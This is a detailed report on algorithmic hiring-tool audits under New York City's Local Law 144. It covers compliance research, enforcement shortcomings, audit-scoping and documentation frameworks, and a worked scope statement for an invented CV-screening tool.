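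DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, describes further limits. The job must belong to an office in the city, even if the employee works remotely. The law covers software that screens applicants at an early stage, even if a person makes the final choice. Software that searches a database of CVs for people to invite to apply needs no audit, even if it rarely selects women, because the people in the database have not yet applied.

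### What the auditor must calculate

For a tool that advances or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The groups are two sexes, seven categories of race or ethnicity, and the 14 combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. The 2020 pymetrics audit compared sexes and races only separately, not in combination.

Some of these groups can be very small. In one of the rule's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women and 215 of 412 White men, the group with the highest selection rate. The women's impact ratio is 0.79, and selecting one more of them would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still publish the group's size and selection rate. A percentage is an odd limit, because in a dataset of 100,000 applicants an auditor could omit the ratio for a group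 of 1,900 people, which is plenty for a reliable comparison.

If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor finds the median score for all applicants and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. This share, called the scoring rate, replaces the selection rate in the impact ratio. The median may be far from the score an applicant needs to advance. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores, and 15 of them are men, the women's ratio at that cut-off is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. The employer would have to publish the ratio of 1 but not the ratio of 0.33.

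The auditor must normally use records from the tool's use on real applicants. These records may come from several employers and different kinds of job, although pooling them can hide adverse impact in individual jobs, as it did in pymetrics' records. An employer may rely on other employers' records only if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP has not defined statistical significance for this purpose, and when test data are used, it requires only that the published summary explain why the auditor used them and where they came from.

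The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the city does not approve auditors, and a vendor may commission an audit of its own product for its customers to use, so the usual conflict of interest remains.

### A duty to publish, but no pass mark

Before using the tool, the employer must post or link to a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, and each group's size, rate and impact ratio. It also gives the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool, and it must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

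Local Law 144 does not forbid any audit result. In another of the rule's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of people in the highest-scoring groups, which gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

The employer might be breaking another law, because city, state and federal laws prohibit discrimination. DCWP passes complaints about discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Burrows calls traditional civil rights law one of the few tools for holding anyone to account when automated hiring goes wrong. The federal government's retreat from disparate-impact liability matters in New York too, because Local Law 144 relies on other laws to deal with bad results.

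This arrangement may discourage employers from publishing their results. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it, and a large employer might reasonably fear that lawsuit more than the penalty it risks by publishing nothing. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, though the law does not make clear whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant.

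### Looking for the audits

Four months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University searched for evidence of compliance. Acting as job seekers, they spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its pages on two job sites (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

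| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both a report and a notice. When students failed to find a report, they had clicked through an average of 19 pages. Some employers mixed the audits in with privacy policies, diversity statements and financial reports. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

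The sample does not represent all employers in the city. Most of the sampled employers had recently hired Cornell graduates or offered popular internships, so the sample probably included few restaurants or warehouses. The researchers also drew the sample from a list to which they had added employers already known to have published audits, which probably raised the share that complied.

### Null compliance

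It is tempting to conclude that 373 of the 391 employers broke the law, but Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can tell. An employer with no visible audit or notice may be in any of these positions:

- It does not use such a tool.
- It uses one but has not heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
- It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for the results.
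- It has an audit but keeps it private to reduce its legal risk.
- It has sent the notice to applicants by email or post.
- It has published the documents somewhere hard to find.

The researchers call this situation null compliance. The term doesn't accuse any employer, because outsiders can't tell an employer that uses no software from one that is hiding a bad audit.

Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they cannot calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers. If 40 of the 391 employers used covered tools, 18 reports would mean that 45% of those employers had published an audit. If 300 did, the rate would be 6%. The emails did little to show how many were covered, because 23 of the 26 employers that replied said the law did not apply to them, and the researchers had no way to check.

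Null compliance also makes the published results hard to interpret. Of the 18 reports, 13 were unique, and these contained 386 impact ratios, only nine of them below 0.8. Most tools in use may have had fairly small disparities between groups, but there is some evidence that employers withheld bad results. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. Some also thought many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. It did not answer the researchers' questions.

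### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later assembled a larger collection for *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 employers and vendors. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results were lost unless somebody had saved a copy.

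At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This share is much higher than the earlier finding of nine low ratios in 386, partly because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios, so if 9 in every 386 were low and these were scattered at random, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one. The later study also covered a longer period and many more audits.

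A tool can fall short of the rule by chance, so the 53% does not mean that half of the tools discriminate. Suppose a tool advances half of all applicants, regardless of group. By chance alone, it would advance fewer than 40% of a group of 50 people about 6% of the time. With ten such groups, the chance of at least one falling that low is about 46%. The rule makes a shortfall more likely because it compares every group with the most selected one, which may itself have done well by luck. It does not require the auditor to test whether a gap is larger than chance would produce.

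None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone. Gerchick and colleagues looked separately at each set of comparisons, such as the racial groups in one audit. Of the sets with a low ratio, 41% included a non-White group selected at less than four-fifths of the rate for a White group, and the rest showed no clear trend. This pattern could reflect a mixture of real disparities and chance, but the published figures are not enough to tell how much each contributed.

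Auditors applied the formula in different ways. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible when the most selected group is the standard of comparison. Some auditors had used a different group as the standard, for example because they ignored very small groups. Two of the tools looked for plagiarism or analysed images, and being selected by them was bad for the applicant. If a plagiarism detector flags 8% of women and 4% of men, the formula gives women a ratio of 1 and men a ratio of 0.5, although the women are worse off.

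### Random numbers and repeated results

Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants and 16% used test data. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which kind the remaining 9% used. In some of the audits with test data, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. If an auditor gives 1,000 imaginary men and 1,000 imaginary women random scores, about half of each group will score above the median, and the ratio will be close to 1. The result would be the same for any tool, because the tool had no part in producing the scores. In another set of test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

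Audits that used records of real applicants had a different problem. Reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted about HireVue's tools contained some identical results, which Gerchick and colleagues call "silent duplicates". The audits probably pooled data from different employers, which the rule allows, but the reports did not make clear how much of each employer's own data they contained. Someone applying to JetBlue could not learn from them how the software had treated JetBlue's applicants.

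Some companies nevertheless made broad claims about their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor announced that tools had "passed", even where the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants was unknown.

### Applicants of unknown sex or race

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, this was true of most applicants. Because DCWP forbids guessing this information, auditors had to calculate the ratios from only the applicants who had reported it.

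Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing answers could matter. For any one group, they supposed that every unknown applicant belonged to it. The group's selection rate would be lowest if the tool had rejected all of those people, and highest if it had advanced them all:

selected ÷ (applied + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)

Here "selected" and "applied" count only people known to belong to the group. Dividing both limits by the selection rate of the most selected group gives limits for the impact ratio.

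Suppose a tool advances 40 of 100 women, 50 of 100 men and an unstated number of 50 applicants whose sex is unknown. The published impact ratio for women is 0.8. If the men's rate stays at 50%, different assumptions about the 50 give very different results:

| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All are women, and the tool rejected them | 40 ÷ 150 = 27% | 0.53 |
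| All are women, and the tool advanced them | 90 ÷ 150 = 60% | 1.20 |
| Half are women, and the tool rejected those women | 40 ÷ 125 = 32% | 0.64 |
| Half are women, and the tool advanced those women | 65 ÷ 125 = 52% | 1.04 |
| Half are women, and the tool advanced 40% of them | 50 ÷ 125 = 40% | 0.80 |

The first two rows are the bounds that Gerchick and colleagues used in their main analysis. Both are extreme, because people of both sexes leave the question blank and the tool is unlikely to have treated them all alike. The assumptions also cannot hold for every group at once, since the same 50 people cannot all be women and all be men. The women's ratio could still fall outside these bounds, because they hold the men's rate fixed. If the 50 were 25 women whom the tool advanced and 25 men whom it rejected, the rates would be 52% and 40%, and the women's ratio would be 1.3.

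With these bounds, 70% of the impact ratios in the audits could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, as in the third and fourth rows. They doubted that this milder assumption was realistic, because research on how employers collect such data suggests that people who withhold their race or sex differ from those who state it.

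The calculation shows that some of the audits leave open a wide range of possible ratios. Neither percentage estimates how many tools break the four-fifths rule. Even the 28% assumes that the tool rejected every unknown member of a group. If people who left the question blank fared the same as the rest of their group, as in the last row, the published ratio would be correct. Employers could narrow the range by stating how many of the unknown applicants the tool advanced, but the city's rule does not require this.

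### How the city checked compliance

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools during the period, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints process by calling 311, the city's information line, and three quarters of their calls never reached DCWP. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt add that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Few applicants would even call, since someone who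 receives no notice may not know that software was involved.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication. DCWP had written a workbook for such investigations but did not use it, and did not consult the city's technology office about possible violations.

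The 17 are only potential violations. An investigation might clear some of them, and one company could account for several. Still, the difference between one and 17 is large enough to suggest that DCWP's checks were superficial. All 32 companies in the two reviews had published something, so neither review could show how many others should have. The Comptroller's staff did search federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that might be using covered tools, which DCWP had not done.

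In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), DCWP's commissioner at the time had already told the City Council that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new money to enforce the law. She described its approach as "education-first" and said it had not received a significant number of complaints. Given what happened to the test calls, the small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying.

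DCWP replied to the Comptroller that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, technical help from the city's technology office and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

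Timko and Schmidt know the law well, but they work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and may gain clients if employers expect stricter enforcement. DCI also conducted all the audits in which Gerchick and colleagues found silent duplicates.

### More staff, the same rules

Enforcement may have become stricter in 2026. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP, and the city gave the agency more money and staff and a research division. A November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

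The legal requirements appear unchanged since 2023. In August 2026, DCWP's online guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still linked to the original law and a single rule. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a separate study of how automated tools affect employees. Levine's larger staff will therefore enforce the same definitions and formulas.

### What better enforcement could and could not fix

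Suppose a screening tool ranks few women near the top, and the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants. The employer has at least three ways to keep this disparity from the public.

An employer can give the score slightly less weight than the interview, so that Local Law 144 no longer applies. An inspector who found this gap in coverage could do nothing. The employer can also publish an accurate ratio based on the median score and on records pooled with other employers', even if that ratio looks much better than the one at its own cut-off. This is also lawful, because of a fault in the metric and the data rules. Or the employer can commission the audit, dislike the result and post nothing. Only this last course breaks the law, so it is the only one that more inspectors and larger fines would deter.

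In 86% of the published audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, although the rule requires employers to publish it. They could not identify the job in 62%, but the rule does not require employers to name it. DCWP could deal with the missing dates by reading the audits and contacting the employers, but it would need a change to the rule to deal with the missing jobs.

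Someone needed to check that audits followed even the precise parts of the rule. An official with a spreadsheet could have found most of the impact ratios above 1 in an afternoon. Choosing a better cut-off than the median would be harder, because employers use different cut-offs and may change them for each job.

### What the law revealed

The law did make useful information public. Before it took effect, job seekers had little chance of learning which vendor's software a company used or how different groups had fared. The audits named employers and vendors, and some included low ratios even though a lawyer might have advised against publishing them. Because the rule requires the same figures from everyone, Gerchick and colleagues could combine the audits in one dataset and notice that some results were identical.

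After public comments on its second draft, DCWP added an especially valuable requirement to report how many people's race or sex was unknown. Without that number, nobody could have calculated the bounds, and readers would have had no reason to suspect that an impact ratio might describe only a minority of applicants.

Wright and colleagues think Local Law 144 is most likely to bring change by making employers measure what their hiring tools do and discuss whether they need them. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. Whether its New York applicants are better off depends on the recruiters who now make the decisions, and the law does not require anyone to audit those recruiters.

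## What a clear scope contains and what it fixes

Readers of New York City hiring audits often can't tell which job, which employer's applicants or which version of the software the figures describe. A scope statement should supply those facts. It records what the audit tested, the criterion, the data, the period covered, the auditor's access and what was excluded. It is most useful if the auditor writes it before testing begins and publishes it with the result. Several research teams have proposed procedures for deciding what a scope statement should record, though few call it that.

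### Scoping before there is a product

A developer's own auditors can start earliest. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, describe an internal audit that runs while engineers are still building the system. Most of the team worked at Google. The process has five stages, and each one leaves documents behind:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors review what the product is for and whom it could affect, with little or no testing. The product team supplies its requirements and the principles it has promised to follow. The auditors write an ethical review and an assessment of the social impact.
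2. **Mapping.** The auditors record who is building each part of the system and how the parts fit together. They interview the engineers and start a list of possible failures.
3. **Artifact collection.** The auditors use a checklist to find out which records exist, such as descriptions of the model and its training data. If a record is missing, they can make the product team write it or reconstruct it themselves.
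4. **Testing.** The auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the failures that worry them most. They rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** The auditors compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage and agree a plan for repairs with the engineers. They then gather everything into a file and a summary report.

The list of failures comes from safety engineering, where makers of aircraft and medical devices try to work out, before anyone uses a product, how it could fail.

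Raji and colleagues illustrate the process with two invented clients, one of which wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. During mapping, the auditors realise that the booth may not work for autistic people, or for people from cultures where smiling in photographs is less common. They then find from the records that about 78% of the people in the training photographs are 45 or younger. The auditors might recommend more varied photographs and a button that lets customers choose whether to use the smile trigger.

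The other client wants software to detect child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a child could die if the software misses a case. The auditors might recommend cancelling the project, which is much easier before the client has started to rely on the software.

Because the clients are invented, the examples show how the process should run but not whether it works. Raji and colleagues also leave open how close the error rates for different groups have to be, a question engineers are bound to ask after testing. They suggest that auditors could develop limits like those in safety engineering, but they don't propose any. They acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests.

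Some evidence from real projects suggests that timing matters. Kim and colleagues tried out an assurance process for outside assessors on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where managers had wanted to show they were doing something with AI. Nobody had properly consulted the people who would use it, and one designer said the team was "building something that no one was asking for". The firm never deployed it. The other system was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. Three successive teams had worked on it, and a staff member who was to use it struggled to answer questions about decisions made long before.

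Kim and colleagues conclude that an early assessment may be the most valuable kind if money is short. They studied both systems in retrospect, so they can't know whether the firm would have listened to an early warning. But the gaps in people's memories are a good reason to write the scope down while those who made the decisions are still there.

### Deciding in advance what counts as a pass

Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, propose what they call a criterion audit. An independent auditor takes a law or standard, breaks it down into conditions that evidence can settle, and decides whether the system meets all of them. The model is the financial audit, in which an accountant compares a company's statements with published accounting rules. The auditor works through five steps:

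1. Learn what the system does and how the company uses it.
2. Collect the company's evidence for each condition.
3. Check that the evidence is true, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation.
4. Publish a report that states whether the system met each condition, and the overall result.
5. Issue a certificate that records the pass or failure.

Lam and colleagues turned New York City's hiring law into 14 conditions. Eight concern the analysis of selection rates, and one of these adds a test of statistical significance. Three require the company to put someone in charge of the risk of bias, and three require it to have assessed that risk. The conditions are meant to work together. For example, if the company's risk assessment notes that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results, the auditor checking the impact ratios should ask whether they reflect who reaches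 that page. The auditor could then correct for the law's unrealistic use of the median score.

However, none of the 14 conditions sets a minimum impact ratio. The company has to calculate its ratios properly and disclose them, but a scoring tool with a ratio of 0.33 could apparently meet every condition. A pass would mean that the company had analysed bias competently, not that it had found little. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that their audits can be no better than the law behind them. Fixing the conditions in advance stops an auditor from lowering the standard after seeing the results, but the standard could still be low from the start.

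Lam and colleagues prefer to let the company run the tests while the auditor checks them. This is cheaper, and they argue that auditors are poor judges of the rigour of their own tests. But the auditor then depends on evidence the company has chosen. The framework also allows auditors to combine this approach with running their own tests, which seems safer. Lam and colleagues all work for BABL AI, a company that sells these audits, as the paper discloses. BABL AI conducted the audits in 16% of the New York reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

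The process that Kim and colleagues designed produces grades instead of a single pass or failure. Assessors work out who is responsible for each stage of the project, then follow a set of interview questions for everyone from executives to the people the system affects. They also collect data, code and documents. A scoring guide describes four levels of practice, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and assessors use it to grade both how the team worked and what resulted. The final report gives one of four verdicts:

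- The assessors did not have enough access to judge.
- They had enough access, and the system falls below the basic expectations of the industry.
- The system meets the basic expectations, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
- The system meets best practice.

The verdict of insufficient access is particularly useful because it prevents a company from getting a mild pass by withholding its records. In the trials, however, the researchers did not collect data, performance results or documents from either organisation, so they tested the interviews but not the part of the process that deals with results.

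Gerchick and colleagues want regulators to publish guidelines on how to reach a verdict from an audit's figures. One New York auditor passed tools despite large gaps in the data, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Clients with bad results may not have published them, but without guidelines a reader can't tell what would have made a tool fail.

### Saying how sure the auditor is

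Two auditors can reach the same verdict with very different amounts of evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI models:

| Level | Time and access | Example of a finding | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months, mostly sending queries to one system | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Practices that differ from the documents, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
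| 2. Moderate | Months, with partial access to internals, company records and staff from several departments | The auditor repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years, with full access to the models and continuous monitoring | The company has had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
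| 4. Very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The level describes the auditor's confidence, so an auditor could reach level 3 and report that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 would cost $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought only level 1 was achievable straight away and the top two levels needed more research. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and would benefit from more demand for audits.

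Brundage and colleagues are especially worried about what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part of a company correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. An auditor might test the company's best-known product and miss a riskier model that only staff use. The company might loosen a filter the week after the audit. Components that are safe separately might be unsafe in combination. A company might also protect its public product well but leave the model files easy to steal. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

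Few employers would pay $300,000 to check a CV screener, but any auditor can include a column like the last one in the table. An employer who reads that the auditor "took the vendor's description of its training data on trust" knows to ask more about that data.

### Recording the audit so others can check it

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard record to go with an audit report. It covers six subjects:

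- who the auditors are and what they know about this kind of system
- what they tested, including the version, what they left out and when the findings will go out of date
- how they tested it and how to interpret the scores
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- how the company chose and paid them
- who reviewed the work and how readers can report mistakes

For each subject, the auditors justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. This record can be a section of the main report, and they can black out sensitive details.

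To see how much of this auditors already disclose, the researchers examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to 2025. They scored each topic 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a full one. Descriptions of what the auditors tested averaged 1.25, access and resources averaged 0.35, and the choice and payment of auditors averaged 0.15. Only three reports mentioned selection, contracts or conflicts of interest, and they mostly described arrangements for the people who took the same tests as the AI for comparison, rather than for the auditors. No report stated what would make its findings out of date.

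These scores measure disclosure, not quality. A report that said nobody had reviewed it and explained why could receive full marks for that subject. An audit card can therefore help readers recognize a weak audit, but it doesn't improve the testing.

Even a full report is of little use if people can't find it or compare it with the next one. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 New York audit reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. The reports often lacked version numbers, so the researchers could not tell whether a changed impact ratio reflected a different tool or different applicants. Some of the 2024 audits appeared to reuse the previous year's data. In other reports, the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied, although the same table listed all three figures. Someone also took one report off a website before the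 researchers had saved a proper copy.

Many of their ten recommendations are as ordinary as these problems. Each audit would state the tool's version number, the date of first use and the period the data cover, in a machine-readable format. Employers would post audits at a predictable web address and keep the old ones online. They would also send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them all. They could not use a tool until they had registered a compliant audit of it. Public registration would reduce null compliance, since anyone could check whether an employer known to use a covered tool had registered an audit. It would not help where an employer keeps its software secret or decides for itself that the law does not apply.

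Other recommendations concern content, such as checking for discrimination based on disability, pregnancy and age, and naming the people at the company who reviewed the results. Gerchick and colleagues doubt that even all ten recommendations would be enough to make audits effective.

### What developers' records supply

Auditors can often start with records developers have already made. A model card briefly describes a model. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the original proposal for model cards has nine sections, on topics such as the version, the people responsible, performance measures, training and test data, and ethical considerations. A datasheet describes a dataset, including how its makers collected it and whether it contains information about people. Logs record what the system did and when someone changed it.

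For a CV screener, the auditor can learn from the model card which version to ask for and what the vendor designed it to do. The datasheet might show that the training CVs all came from banks. The logs might show that the vendor replaced the model in March, in which case the auditor should not combine results from before and after the change.

These records often don't exist. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) counted 55,280 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in July 2022. Only 21,902 of them, about 40%, had a model card with anything in it.

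Existing cards tend to be least detailed on the subjects that matter most to an auditor. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) sampled 100 cards from the same site and found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture, performance measures and the computing power it needs. Safety, bias and limitations often came up but rarely in any depth. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compared ten model cards with ethical guidelines and likewise found that developers emphasised capability and reliability and neglected fairness. Some of these gaps are deliberate; *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes a study in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented.

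A detailed record may also be wrong. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claim and what independent users get. Scoring developers on how many fields they fill in wouldn't solve this, because a completed entry can be inaccurate, or accurate but missing the most important fact. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard format for reporting test results, warns that developers may present a high score for completeness as proof of rigorous testing.

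An auditor should therefore treat a developer's records as claims to test. The auditor can usually repeat one of the reported tests and compare the version on the card with the version in the logs. The Dutch inspectorate found the swapped formulas in OXREC by comparing the software with the published method.

### A scope statement for a CV screener

The following statement combines these ideas in an invented case. An insurance company uses a tool called CV Ranker to choose which applicants for call-centre jobs to phone. The tool scores each CV out of 100, and recruiters phone everyone who scores at least 70, which is about a fifth of applicants. The last column lists the failure that each line addresses. "Discloses only" marks a line that makes a problem known to readers but doesn't reduce it.

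| Line | Text | Failure addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision at stake | Should the insurer keep using CV Ranker to decide which call-centre applicants to phone? | Prevents an audit of a property that has no bearing on the decision |
| Target and version | CV Ranker 3.2, in use throughout 2026, with a cut-off of 70. The auditor compares the tested file with the live one. | Prevents testing of the wrong version or cut-off |
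| Unit of analysis | All call-centre applicants to this insurer, with its six branches combined. No other jobs or employers. | Prevents pooling that hides a disparity, and splitting that makes one too small to detect |
| Affected groups | Women and men, four racial groups, and each combination of sex and race. | Exposes harm to a combination such as Black women, which separate comparisons can hide |
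| Criterion: fairness | *Fail:* a group's impact ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is too large to put down to chance, allowing for the number of groups. *Pass:* the group has at least 1,440 applicants, and its ratio is 0.8 or more even on the worst assumption about missing answers. *Inconclusive:* anything else. | Prevents the choice of a standard after the results are in, and a pass that rests on too little evidence |
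| Criterion: usefulness | Recruiters who can't see the scores judge 200 advanced and 200 rejected CVs, chosen at random. The tool fails unless the share that meets the written job requirements is at least 20 percentage points higher among the advanced CVs. | Exposes a tool that treats groups equally because it barely distinguishes between applicants |
| Data and missing data | Every application from 2026, which the auditor extracts from the live system. The auditor reports how many applicants of unknown sex or race the tool advanced. | Prevents the insurer from leaving out rejected applicants. Exposes a ratio that describes only a minority of them |
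| Access | Scores, outcomes, logs, design documents and staff. The vendor withholds the model's parameters as a trade secret. | **Discloses only:** the auditor can't inspect the model to see whether it infers an applicant's sex |
| Exclusions and reasons | Disability, because the insurer has no data on it. The recruiters' phone calls, because nobody records them. Performance at work, because rejected applicants never do the job. | **Discloses only:** discrimination in any of these areas would go unnoticed |
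| Independence and payment | The insurer chose the auditor from three bidders and paid a fixed fee before testing. The auditor sells nothing else to the insurer or the vendor. | **Discloses only:** the auditor may still want next year's contract |
| Expiry | 31 December 2027, or as soon as the version, the cut-off or the job requirements change. | Prevents the use of an old result for a different system |
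| Action on a failure | The head of recruitment stops using the scores within five working days. After an inconclusive result, the auditor repeats the test with six more months of data. The auditor publishes this page with the result, whatever it is. | Prevents the insurer from ignoring or hiding a failure, if the contract makes these promises binding |

The figure of 1,440 people in each group comes from applying the usual sample-size formula to selection rates of 20% and 16%, an impact ratio of 0.8: 7.85 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.84) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 1,440. If the insurer receives applications from about 1,500 women and 1,500 men a year, six months of data would include only about 750 of each, which is too few. There will be fewer Black women, so the result for them may well be inconclusive, and reporting that is more honest, if less satisfying, than reporting a pass.

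The scope's line on missing data can change the verdict. Suppose the tool advances 300 of 1,500 men and 285 of 1,500 women, an impact ratio of 0.95 for women. Another 150 applicants did not state their sex. If nobody reports how the tool treated them, the worst possibility for women is that all 150 were men whom the tool advanced. The men's selection rate would then be 450 ÷ 1,650, or 27%, and the women's ratio would fall to 0.70, so the result would be inconclusive.

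Now suppose the auditor reports that the tool advanced 30 of the 150 and rejected 120. In the worst case, the 30 were all men and the 120 were all women. The rates would then be 330 ÷ 1,530 for men and 285 ÷ 1,620 for women, a ratio of 0.82, which is a pass. Without this one additional number, the result would have been inconclusive, and the insurer would have had to collect more data to establish that the tool passes.

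Some of the other numbers are harder to justify. No formula produces the 20 percentage points in the usefulness test, and a disappointed applicant might want a higher figure than the vendor would accept. Recruiters' opinions are only a proxy for ability, and recruiters may share the tool's biases, especially if the vendor trained it on their past decisions. Writing down the 20-point figure at least lets others object to it before they know the result, though who should have the final say is partly a political question.

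The three lines marked "Discloses only" need remedies from outside the document. For example, describing how the client chose the auditor does not make the auditor more independent. To fix that, the insurer could let someone else assign and pay the auditor.

### How much evidence there is

The case for these procedures rests mostly on argument. Kim and colleagues cite a review which found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective. Their own evidence is also thin. It consists of the two trials and interviews with six experts, whom they found through their contacts and those contacts' recommendations. The experts mostly approved of the process, but they were judging it from a ten-minute presentation. Kim and colleagues say a proper evaluation would follow organisations over several years and compare those that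 used the process with those that didn't.

No such comparison supports the other proposals. The internal audit process comes with invented examples, and the case for criterion audits draws on the experience of a firm that conducts them. Staufer and colleagues measured what reports leave out but not whether fuller reports lead to better decisions.

Related fields offer some indirect evidence. Raji and colleagues cite surveys of tax compliance in several countries, in which a fixed, well-tested audit method was among the most effective ways to get companies to respect the result. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) cites a study of 53 cases in machine learning projects, which examined how data problems led to later failures. Poor documentation helped trigger them in 20% of the cases. This suggests that poor documentation does harm, but it doesn't show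 that good documentation improves audits.

Real audits provide better evidence that a written scope exposes problems than that such documents prevent them. Critics of the pymetrics audit and researchers in New York both relied on limits and gaps that the auditors had disclosed. But the standard for DNA software seems to have changed little in laboratories.

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by planting known faults in a CV screener, giving it to 20 teams of auditors, and having half of the teams write a scope statement before they start. They could then count the faults each team found and ask employers who had read the reports what they thought the audit covered. A scope statement might help readers a great deal even if it didn't help auditors find more faults.

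### What a detailed scope costs

An auditor who follows a fixed plan may miss problems that the plan's writer did not think of. The HireVue audit found a gap between ethnic groups in very short answers, which probably nobody would have listed as a criterion beforehand. If CV Ranker misread CVs with two columns, an auditor who kept strictly to the statement above might never notice.

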